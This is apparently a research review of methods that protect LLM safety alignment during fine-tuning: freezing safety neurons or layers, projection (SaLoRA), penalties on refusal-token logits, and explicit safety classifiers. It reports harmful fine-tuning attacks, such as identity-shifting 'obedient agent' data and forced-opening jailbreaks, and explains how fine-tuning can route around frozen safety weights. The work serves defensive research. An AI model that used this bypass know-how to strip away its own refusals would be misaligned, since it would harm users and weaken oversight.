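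Li and Kim also tested the safety-layers method on Alpaca. Freezing layers 6 to 14 gave a HEx-PHI rate of 12.1%. Their own method gave the same rate with about a quarter as much of the model frozen, and a rate of 8.2% when they froze the same share as the safety-layers method, 28.1%. These measurements come from a rival team, but they suggest that freezing a band of middle layers also gives some protection.

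The choice of units may matter less than Li and Kim suggest. They compared their method with one by Zhao and colleagues, which selects neurons by their effect on safety data and excludes those that also matter for general text. That method's harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI was 13.3% with only 0.4% of neurons frozen, and 12.4% in a version with 6.3% frozen. HEx-PHI has about 330 prompts, so the three methods differ by roughly four harmful answers. The gap was clearer on AdvBench, where Zhao and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning as judged by the guard model (4.2% against 2.7%).

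In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) froze the layers nearest the input instead of searching for safety weights. They chose those layers because of a separate experiment on forgetting, in which they pretrained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Training it on 20,000 new people then cut its accuracy on the old questions from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Yet after retraining on half of the old questions, it could answer almost all of the other half. The model had kept the facts but stopped using them in answers, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. The changes that caused this seemed to start in the layers nearest the input and spread upward.

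They found something similar with safety. Training Llama 2 7B Chat for ten epochs on ten "identity-shifting" examples, which teach a model to be an absolutely obedient agent, raised its jailbreak rate on AdvBench from 0% to 99.8%. Training it on ten refusals was enough to restore about 99% of its safety. Freezing the bottom three layers during the original attack reduced the jailbreak rate to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15%.

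This is the best result for freezing and the hardest to interpret, because the jailbreak rate doesn't show whether the model still learned the obedient identity. If freezing six layers stopped ten examples from having much effect of any kind, the model would look safe only because the training had failed. Freezing can interfere with learning. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which edited facts in Llama 3 8B, freezing six layers reduced the success of the edits from 62.5% to 51.5%. Zheng and colleagues also say they do not mean the jailbreak result as a defence against jailbreak attacks.

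Their theory does not predict such a sharp difference between three layers and six. For a simplified network of L linear layers, they show that the shift in the final output is at most

L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖X‖

where ε limits the change in each layer's weights, δ limits the size of the original weights, and ‖X‖ is the size of the input. If the bottom n layers cannot change, L − n replaces the first L. In a network with 32 layers, freezing three lowers this limit by 9% and freezing six lowers it by 19%. Something else must explain why the jailbreak rate fell from 79.6% to 1.15%.

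### Why the results disagree

All four approaches have results for Llama 2 7B Chat on AdvBench. For the safety layers, the figures below come from Li and Kim.

| Experiment | What stayed fixed | Fine-tuning data | Attack success without freezing | With freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights, chosen one by one | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% | 89% |
| Li and Kim | About 7.5% of units, after one epoch with about 72% fixed | All of Alpaca | 5.3% | 3.0% |
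| Safety layers | Layers 6 to 14 (28.1% of parameters) | All of Alpaca | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Bottom six layers | 10 identity-shifting examples | 99.8% | 1.15% |

Most of the disagreement between Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim exists before any parameters are frozen. Without freezing, 100 Alpaca examples destroyed the safety of Wei and colleagues' model, while the complete dataset barely affected Li and Kim's. Li and Kim present their method as more robust because it kept the model safe through all of Alpaca, while earlier methods failed after 50 examples. But their model would have stayed fairly safe on AdvBench without any freezing, so the comparison provides little evidence that their method is more robust.

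Different training settings could produce such a gap. The warm-up experiments on SAMSum showed that a gentler start to training can prevent nearly all the damage on some datasets. The scoring may also contribute. Both teams counted answers without refusal phrases as successful attacks, so a model that had started to produce nonsense would look very unsafe. Both explanations are guesses until someone runs the two methods with the same settings.

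Li and Kim's results on other models make the two studies look more compatible, because their method helped much less where ordinary fine-tuning did heavy damage. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, had a HEx-PHI rate of 60.0% without the safety units frozen and 51.8% with about 7.5% of units frozen. For Mistral 7B fine-tuned on school mathematics, the rates were 93.9% and 89.4%, close to the drop from 94% to 89% that Wei and colleagues found, although Mistral was already at 45.5% before fine-tuning. Freezing seems to prevent a fair share of the damage when it is mild, but little of it when it is severe.

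The size of the frozen pieces could still matter. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single entry in a weight matrix. A neuron in the usual sense may have 4,096 incoming weights, and freezing two-thirds of them leaves more than 1,300 that fine-tuning can change, which can alter what the neuron responds to. Li and Kim freeze the whole unit, so its response to a given input cannot change. This is a good reason to prefer freezing whole units, but measuring how much difference it makes would require an experiment that freezes single weights and whole units in the same training run.

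Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't fit this pattern, since their method stopped an attack that otherwise almost always succeeded. Their ten examples all taught one new identity, while Alpaca and Dolly cover many tasks, so the attack may have depended more on the bottom layers. Freezing those layers doesn't seem to be a general solution. In their Llama 3 experiments, Li and Kim froze the first 12 of the model's 32 layers to save computation, apparently in every run, but ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly still raised the HEx-PHI rate from 5.8% to 60.0%.

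### Do safety and usefulness share the same directions?

Freezing safety weights assumes that a model can learn a new task without changing them. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a broader assumption, that safety has its own subspace, on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A subspace is a set of directions in which weights or hidden states can vary. If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it without affecting anything else.

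Ponkshe and colleagues compared each model's weights before and after safety training, which was the developer's whole alignment process in some tests and a run on safe answers only in others. They found the main directions of the difference, then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions. The harmful and mathematical updates lay in them to about the same extent, whereas the harmful one should have lain in them more if the directions were specific to safety. They also report that keeping these directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping random ones, so the directions seemed to be important for learning in general.

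In some cases, keeping the main safety directions worked little or no better than keeping random ones. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 2.80 to 4.07. Keeping three-quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66 for the main safety directions and about 3.55 for random ones. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the scores were 1.90 for the main safety directions and 1.92 or 1.83 for random ones, depending on how the researchers drew them.

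In another test, the researchers simulated a customer whose data is partly harmful by mixing 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data. They then removed the main safety directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. They found no single layer in which removing the safety directions reduced harmfulness without also reducing accuracy.

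They then compared the updates with each other, in case safety had a subspace somewhere outside the directions they had chosen. If Q and R are matrices whose columns are the main directions of two updates, with k and m columns, the overlap is

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces with 100 directions each, in a space of 4,096, would have an overlap of about 0.02. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push a model's safety in opposite ways, so one might expect them to use the same directions. But the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. For the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics.

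Part of this overlap could arise because the researchers started from base models, which do not reliably answer questions. Training such a model on safe answers also teaches it to answer questions in general, and mathematics training builds on the same skill. Some overlap would therefore appear even if refusals had their own directions.

In the last test, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one mathematical and two harmful, through the models and compared the main directions in which the hidden states varied. The directions for the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematical one. The researchers conclude from all four tests that safety is "not linearly separable" from usefulness.

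For hidden states, that conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Suppose harmless prompts produce the states (10, −1) and (−10, −1), and harmful ones produce (10, 1) and (−10, 1). Both groups vary mainly along the first coordinate, so their main directions overlap completely. Yet a linear probe could separate them perfectly using the sign of the second coordinate. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in Llama 2 7B Chat. More than half of these classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Shared directions are therefore a problem for freezing, but not necessarily for a classifier head.

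### The case for localisation

A defender of localisation can accept most of these findings. Wei and colleagues also found that the directions most important for safety matter for utility too. Removing the top one out of 4,096 cut the model's average accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. They found a part specific to safety only after excluding what mattered for utility. When they removed the top six safety directions but protected the top 96 for utility, attack success rose to 71% and accuracy stayed at 0.58. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest directions without excluding what mattered for utility, so they could have missed a small part specific to safety. They also tested only directions, which usually combine many neurons, and not individual neurons.

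Li and Kim worked with individual neurons and conclude that the neuron is the basic functional unit of safety in a language model. If most neurons served a single function, developers might be able to freeze the ones that handle safety and train the rest on the customer's task.

But a customer's task may still need a neuron that has only one job. For example, the model may need a neuron that responds to drug doses both to refuse a request about poisoning and to answer a pharmacy's customers. In Li and Kim's terms, that neuron would be a complex unit. More importantly, freezing fails if other neurons can learn during fine-tuning to produce a harmful answer on their own, and we can't tell from a neuron's job in the finished model whether they will.

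Li and Kim's results suggest that neurons' roles change during training. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly without freezing anything and scored the units again, about two-thirds of the safety-critical units had become complex units, and some complex units had become utility-critical. Freezing reduced these changes but could not prevent the rest of the model from taking on new roles.

### How a model can get around intact weights

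The model's answer depends on both the frozen units and the rest of the model. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the model turns the final sum into scores for possible next words. Suppose that, for a harmful request, frozen safety units add 3 to the score for starting a refusal and the rest of the model adds 1. The score for starting a helpful answer is 2. If these are the only two options, the probability of refusing is σ(4 − 2) = 0.88. The pharmacy chain now fine-tunes the model on its harmless dialogues, all of which contain full answers. Training raises the helpful score by 3, and because the data contains no harmful requests, nothing in training discourages the same increase for them. The frozen units still add 3 to the refusal score, but the probability of refusing falls to σ(4 − 5) = 0.27.

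This is bypass, and it resembles what Guo and colleagues saw with the logit lens, where compliant words outscored refusal words even as the refusal words gained strength. Wei and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a route, so this is a proposed explanation of their results. It is plausible because a model with 7 billion parameters still has more than 2 billion left to train when 67% of its weights are frozen.

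Input drift can weaken the frozen units at the same time. If changes in earlier layers cut a unit's activation from 1 to 0.4, its contribution to the refusal score falls from 3 to 1.2. Freezing every layer below the unit would prevent this. Zheng and colleagues' method freezes the bottom six layers, but the layers above can still drift.

A LoRA adapter can change what a safety unit does even when the unit's stored weights are frozen. When Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, 27.2% of answers received the highest harmfulness score after LoRA, compared with 18.8% after full fine-tuning and 9% when the safety-critical and complex units stayed fixed. They take this as evidence that protecting the right units matters more than limiting how many weights change. Besides freezing the safety weights, a provider that offers LoRA would have to keep the adapter from modifying the safety units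 or restrict the directions in which it can change the model.

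## Keeping task updates out of the safety parameters

Even when a provider freezes the safety weights, fine-tuning can change the rest of the model in ways that cancel their effect. A provider can instead restrict the task update so that training on the customer's data avoids changing the parts of the model that safety depends on. Most methods of this kind come from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another. A network often loses its first task while learning its second, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Here, the old task is refusing harmful requests and the new one is learning from the customer's data.

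### Four remedies for forgetting

The most thorough remedy is to give each task its own parameters. In a progressive network, each new task gets a new column of layers that takes input from the older columns but leaves them unchanged. Language models can instead use one LoRA adapter per task. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes LoRA variants that keep medical, legal and financial knowledge in separate adapters, and treats safety as another domain.

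Masking, which includes freezing safety weights, does something similar within the existing weights. It reserves the weights that matter most for the old task, so training on the new task changes only the others.

Penalties leave every weight trainable but make some changes expensive. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It trains on the loss

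L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its Fisher information (how sensitive the old task is to that weight) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two weights have F = 9 and F = 1, λ is 1, and the new task pulls on both with a constant slope of 0.9. The first weight settles 0.1 away from its old value and the second 0.9 away. As λ grows, both movements shrink towards zero, so a very strong penalty amounts to freezing.

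Replay mixes old training data into the new data. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model generate its own safety data for replay. When the model's answer to a harmful request is unsafe, the method uses a prompt that labels the request harmful and instructs the model to refuse. Generating the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor, and the provider can reuse the data for other customers.

| Remedy | Applied to safety | Does safety get its own parameters? |
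|---|---|---|
| Columns or adapters | One adapter for safety, another for the task | Yes |
| Masks | Freeze the weights that matter for refusals | Yes, taken from the ordinary weights |
| Penalties | Make changes to those weights costly | No, all weights can still move |
| Replay | Mix refusals into the customer's data | No |

Projection is related to masking, but it reserves directions instead of individual weights. A direction can combine thousands of weights, and fine-tuning can still change each one as long as the combination stays the same.

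### SaLoRA: projecting updates away from safety features

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first measured input drift. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat to recognise harmful requests paired with safe responses. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer. The researchers concluded that LoRA changes the features that trigger refusals, and designed an adapter that cannot move a layer's output along the main ones.

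For a layer with weights W, the method has four steps:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and record the layer's outputs.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the 32 directions in which these outputs are largest, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
3. Compute the safety module C = I − UUᵀ, which removes those directions from any vector it multiplies.
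4. Freeze C and W, and train the adapter with its output passing through C. The layer then computes Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x, where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values.

For example, suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and its outputs for harmful requests lie mainly along u = (0.6, 0.8). Then C has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The prescription-forgery request produces Wx = (3, 4), whose component along u is 5. Training on the pharmacy's data produces an adapter that adds (−2, −1) for this request. With ordinary LoRA, the output becomes (1, 3), and its component along u falls to 3. With the safety module, the adapter can add only C(−2, −1) = (−0.8, 0.6), so the output becomes (2.2, 4.6) and its component along u is still 5.

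This prevents fine-tuning from overwriting the safety parameters in the chosen direction, but not from bypassing them. The adapter still changes the output, and later layers can learn to use that change to trigger compliance.

The chosen directions carry grammar and subject matter as well as safety, because they are the largest ones in the hidden states for harmful requests and refusals. Safety directions also overlap with ones useful for other tasks. C blocks only 32 directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs, but with LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA still did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues fixed this by starting the adapter in directions that matter for the task, which they find from a sample of the customer's data.

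The method adds little computing time. On an A100 processor, preparation took 0.12 hours and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 hours of training for LoRA. The saved adapter is twice as large because the user also needs its starting values. After training, the developer multiplies C into B, so the finished model contains an adapter but no safety module.

The researchers trained four models on Alpaca and tested them on AdvBench requests that they had not used to build C. They also tested SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects the adapter after training. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain, SafeLoRA takes its safety directions from the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained weights, so it needs no safety data. (*CSULoRA* (2026) starts from the same difference but shrinks the other directions gradually instead of deleting them.) The harmful-answer rates at rank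 16, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

Average task performance was also higher with SaLoRA, but only because of one test. On eight commonsense tests, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 62.3% with SaLoRA at rank 32 and 60.5% with LoRA. LoRA scored 31.1% on HellaSwag, not far above guessing, but was slightly ahead on the other seven tests.

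The safety results also have a weakness, because the test requests came from the same dataset as the prompts used to build C. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) took its safety examples from a different dataset and added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. SaLoRA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in eight of ten comparisons on mathematics, medical questions and news classification. For Llama 2 7B Chat trained on medical questions, average attack success was 25.0% with SaLoRA and 16.1% with ordinary LoRA. Both versions of the model refused almost all plain requests, so nearly all the difference came from jailbreaks. Li and colleagues had tried one jailbreak method on Llama 3.1 8B and found SaLoRA about as safe as the original model. Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their set-up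 did not disadvantage projection methods in general, since SafeLoRA, another rival that uses projection, was safer than ordinary LoRA in nine of the same ten comparisons.

### AlignGuard-LoRA: a penalty on sensitive directions

AlignGuard-LoRA adapts elastic weight consolidation to LoRA. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, find the most sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix F and split the adapter's update into a part that lies in them, ΔW_A, and the rest, ΔW_T. The training loss is

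L = L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖² + λ_NC E

where H is an optional weighting for the task part and E penalises overlap between the two parts. Despite the split, this is a penalty and not separation. Both parts belong to one adapter, and the sensitive part can still move if the task gains enough from it.

A more basic problem is how the method chooses its directions. Elastic weight consolidation computes F on the old task, which here would be refusal. Das and colleagues describe computing F from the loss on the new task, which identifies the directions that matter for the customer's data. They report that movement in these directions lowers refusal accuracy, so the penalty may still protect safety. But it should also slow learning in the directions the new task needs most.

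They tested a Llama 3 model on language-understanding tasks from benchmarks such as GLUE. For safety, they built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. They report that the model lost up to 50% less safety than with standard fine-tuning, and that its GLUE scores were within a few points of full fine-tuning. The 50% figure is the best case, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The method has at least four settings to tune, and they acknowledge that its performance depends heavily on them.

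### Freezing weights in different coordinates

Kim and colleagues also use a mask. They argue that safety is spread across many individual weights, so freezing some of them still lets fine-tuning change the rest. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates where safety should be more concentrated, then applies the mask to those coordinates.

WSR-Tune takes its new coordinates from each layer's inputs. Let H be the matrix of hidden states entering a layer when the model reads harmful requests paired with refusals. The main directions of HHᵀ form the columns of a matrix U, and the rewritten weights are W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one of these directions. WSR-Tune measures how sensitive the safety loss is to each entry, freezes the top 10% in each layer and trains the rest.

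For example, an output with weights (3, 4) has weights (5, 0) when measured along the new directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If fine-tuning may change only the second of these new weights and raises it to 2, the original weights become (4.6, 2.8). Both original weights have changed, but the response to the input (0.6, 0.8) is still 5. An ordinary mask that froze the second original weight at 4 and let the first rise to 4.6 would have changed this response to 5.96.

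The researchers fine-tuned six models on school mathematics (GSM8K) or harder competition problems (MATH). Attack success is the average over plain AdvBench requests and three jailbreak methods. All figures are percentages:

| Model and task | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
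| Llama 2 13B Chat, GSM8K | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 8.7 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The gains are large for the two Llama 2 models and modest for the others. Preparing the coordinates took about nine and a half minutes, and training took 39 minutes. In a LoRA version, attack success for Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 36.2% to 33.5%.

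The contribution of the new coordinates is less clear. When Kim and colleagues applied the same mask to Llama 2 7B Chat in the original coordinates, attack success was 9.2% and accuracy 40.4%. Freezing important weights therefore accounted for most of the drop from 20.8%, and the new coordinates removed another 2.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat. That 2.3-point gap is not very reliable, because mixing up the output coordinates, which should make no difference in theory, raised attack success from 6.9% to between 8.2% and 8.4%. The coordinates mattered much more on a different safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. With 10% of parameters frozen, attack success was 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

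The amount frozen had little effect. Attack success for Llama 2 7B Chat was 6.8% with 1% frozen, 6.9% with 10% and 8.1% with 30%. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales each coordinate separately, so training in new coordinates takes a different path even if nothing is frozen. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show how much of the protection comes from the change of coordinates alone, but the published tests all freeze at least 1%.

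The new coordinates do not isolate safety either, although they target it better than the original ones. On examples that the researchers had not used to build the mask, the frozen part covered 53% of the activation energy (the squared size of the hidden states) for safety data and 36% for mathematics, which is still a good deal of overlap. The ratio between the two percentages was 1.48, up from 1.12 in the original coordinates.

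### Constraining refusal words instead

A penalty can also act on the model's output and ignore where safety is stored. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose words that are common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". Their method, safety token regularization, holds the logits of these words (their scores before conversion into probabilities) close to the original model's by adding this term to the loss:

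(λ/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓₜₖ − ℓₜₖ*)²

Here T is the length of the example, ℓₜₖ is the fine-tuned model's logit for refusal word k at position t, and ℓₜₖ* is the original model's. The method compares these logits on the customer's own data, so it needs no harmful prompts.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmful-answer rate of 2.9% when the penalty covered only the word "I", compared with 3.5% for SaLoRA and 23.7% for LoRA. At rank 32, the rate was 0% with the penalty and 4.4% with SaLoRA. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 0% with the penalty and 62.3% with LoRA. The penalty had little effect on learning. In one Alpaca test, a stronger penalty cut attack success from 16.7% to 0.6%, while the loss on held-out task data rose only from 0.79 to 0.81. Each training step with the penalty took 1.34 times as long as with LoRA.

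Penalising randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, which suggests that the tokens' meanings explain only part of the effect. A logit is roughly the product of the final hidden state and a fixed vector for that token. Holding a few logits steady therefore limits how far the final hidden state moves in a few directions, whatever the tokens mean. This is similar to SaLoRA's projection, except that the penalty acts only at the end of the network and limits movement without blocking it completely.

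Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5 7B before and after its developer's instruction and safety training, and selected the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in answers to harmful requests. These include "cannot", but also "or" and "but". Raising these tokens' logits in the pretrained model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the logits of random tokens gave 35.0%. Their method, PACT, penalises differences between the fine-tuned and original models' relative probabilities for the selected tokens, with more weight on those that rose most.

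Harmful training data creates a difficulty for any such penalty. After reading a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, even the original model becomes less likely to refuse, so it sets a poor example. PACT therefore runs the original model a second time on the answer alone, without the request, and blends the two predictions. With 10% harmful examples mixed into school mathematics, attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was as follows, with task accuracy in brackets (all in per cent):

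| Model | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0 (56.6) | 94.5 (81.7) | 44.5 (73.7) | 29.5 (80.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 (73.4) | 87.0 (75.6) | 9.0 (72.9) | 0.0 (75.8) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 (42.8) | 77.0 (46.4) | 13.0 (39.9) | 4.0 (44.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 (73.5) | 86.0 (75.7) | 57.0 (78.7) | 14.5 (79.8) |

The choice of tokens explains only a little of the drop in attack success. In a test on news classification, penalising changes across the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the second prediction, made without the request, lowered it to 10.5%.

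### Does separation add anything over a penalty?

There is little sign so far that keeping task updates out of the safety parameters works better than a penalty on refusal words. On benign data, SaLoRA and the penalty differ by less than a point at rank 16. Bach and Tran's figures for SaLoRA are identical to those in the original paper, so they probably did not rerun it, and small differences in set-up could explain the gap. On harmful data, PACT beat SafeLoRA's projection in both safety and accuracy on all four models. Both methods were tested on the same data, though PACT's own developers ran the comparison. Kim and colleagues did not include a refusal-word penalty among their baselines, so nobody has shown how the best masking method compares with one.

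Separation has practical advantages. SaLoRA adds about 1% to training time once C is ready, because it doesn't have to run the original model alongside the new one. Its constraint also holds exactly however long training runs, while a strong enough task objective can outweigh a penalty. Bach and Tran used a larger λ for high-risk data, which requires knowing beforehand which data is dangerous. But SaLoRA's constraint applies to how a layer responds to a given input, so a model can satisfy it and still answer a harmful request.

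### Whether a fixed projection stays valid

SaLoRA and WSR-Tune compute their directions once, from the original model, and keep them fixed throughout training. This partly answers the curvature argument, because training cannot move the model in a direction that the projection blocks at every step. But the directions that matter for safety can still change as the rest of the model changes.

In the two-output example, SaLoRA protects u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose later layers change until they rely on (0.8, 0.6) to recognise a harmful request. Although the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, a permitted change of length 5 along (0.8, −0.6) moves the component along the new direction by 1.4 and leaves the component along u unchanged. Changes to earlier layers can also alter this layer's input. If they reduce Wx from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), the component along u drops from 5 to 2.5, and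 C doesn't prevent this because it acts only on the adapter's output.

The available evidence is reassuring for short training. After SaLoRA fine-tuning, the original probes were about as accurate as before, so the features had not drifted far. Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs and still measured low attack success, but they did not report whether their coordinates still matched the model's safety features. A direct test would recompute U at intervals during training and measure its overlap with the original. Updating the projection during training might not help, because new directions taken from a damaged model might preserve the damage.

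### Who has to apply these methods

All of these methods work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses them. A company that hosts the training can impose a projection, a mask or a penalty on every customer's run. SafeLoRA is the easiest to impose because it edits the adapter after training and doesn't change the training itself. Customers who control their own training can use ordinary LoRA instead.

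The protection also ends with the training run. If the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its model with SaLoRA and then passes the weights to a branch that uses ordinary LoRA, C does not constrain the second update.

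## Classification tokens and explicit safety bits

Projections and penalties try to preserve a judgement about harm that is not explicit anywhere in the model. A developer can instead train the model to compute this judgement at one fixed place, where code can read it and the rest of the network can use it. Researchers have done this with either a classification token added to the text or a single bit between two layers of the network. Both designs do well against hostile prompts, but nobody seems to have published a test of either one after further fine-tuning. Any argument that they would survive it therefore depends on experiments with similar tokens and inferences from their architecture.

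### A token for the safety judgement

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, build on their earlier hypothesis that safety training teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. They argue that ordinary training leaves this choice implicit and that other goals, such as tone and phrasing, dilute it. Their remedy gives the choice its own token, called CLS after a similar token in the older language model BERT, and its own classifier head. The head reads the final hidden state of CLS and classifies the text as benign or malicious. (Some other classifiers avoid adding a token by reading the tokens that already mark the start of the assistant's turn.)

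CLS stands at the very start of the text. In an ordinary language model each token can read only the tokens before it, so a token in first place would learn nothing about the request. Li and Kim therefore change the attention mask, which sets whose hidden states each token can read:

| Stage | What CLS can read | What can read CLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All other tokens | Nothing |
| Alignment | The request | The response, but not the request |

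The pretraining mask does not change next-token prediction. The alignment mask lets information flow from the request to CLS and from CLS to the response, so the model can learn to answer differently when CLS indicates harm.

The loss during alignment is

L = L_sft + λ · L_cls

where L_sft is the usual loss on the response, L_cls is the classifier's cross-entropy (its penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) and λ is 0.1 or 0.01. The small λ keeps classification from dominating the training. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers first trained on Wikipedia for three epochs, with labels from a Llama 3 guard model. They then used 29,600 requests, half of them malicious and paired with refusals. Skipping the Wikipedia stage made the model only slightly less safe.

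### Checking the answer as it grows

The first judgement covers the request alone. As the model writes, the system recomputes CLS to judge the new text as well, and what CLS reads depends on the earlier judgements:

- If the request looked malicious, CLS reads the request and the first 10 tokens of the answer.
- If the request looked benign, CLS reads only the latest 10 tokens.
- If the judgement switches from benign to malicious partway through, CLS reads from 10 tokens before the switch to 10 tokens after it, so that a single alarming word does not settle the matter.

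When the request looks malicious, the system inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence. If the judgement changes to malicious later, the system inserts the same phrase after the judgement has held for a set number of checks, at most three. Removing either this rule or the special attention rules made the model clearly less safe.

Checking after every token takes a lot of computation, so Li and Kim check often at first, then less often, and eventually stop. This schedule was about as safe as constant checking and added fewer than 20 tokens of processing for every 100 generated. It would miss harmful text that first appears after the checks stop.

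Li and Kim compared four versions of Llama 2 7B: one with supervised training on the same data, one with DPO added, Meta's official chat model and their own. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | Supervised | Supervised and DPO | Official chat | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| HEx-PHI, forced opening | 92.7 | 21.5 | 60.9 | 1.2 |
| AdvBench, forced opening | 92.7 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
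| HarmBench, optimised suffix | 41.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench, nested scenarios | 38.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| AdvBench, altered sampling settings | 89.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

CLS helped most when the attacker forced the answer to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". A forced opening does not change the request, so the head can still classify the request correctly before the answer starts.

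Diffuse training came close to CLS on several of these tests, and the DPO version matched or beat it on the last two. The Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening had rates of 2.8% to 4.5% under forced openings of different lengths, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for CLS. The scoring may also favour CLS a little, because the Llama 3 guard model that labelled the Wikipedia text also helped judge the answers. An answer counted as harmful only if the guard model flagged it and GPT-4 agreed, so the scoring could miss the same harmful answers as the classifier.

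The method had little effect on general ability. Adding CLS to Mistral 7B cut attack success on plain AdvBench requests from 42.3% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 41.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and fell from 59.1% to 58.2% on MMLU. The preprint does not include an over-refusal test, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

### A safety bit between the layers

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, put the judgement in the middle of the network. They split Llama 3.2 1B into a lower and an upper half and inserted a module between them, which works as follows:

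1. An encoder processes the lower half's hidden states. Each token in it can read the whole prompt, including later tokens.
2. A linear layer turns the result into several numbers. The first, z₀, sets the safety bit: s = 1 (safe) if z₀ is above zero, and s = 0 (unsafe) otherwise. The others define some extra bits, u.
3. A second linear layer, the read-out, converts s and u into a vector r.
4. An attention block combines r with the lower half's hidden states and passes the result to the upper half.

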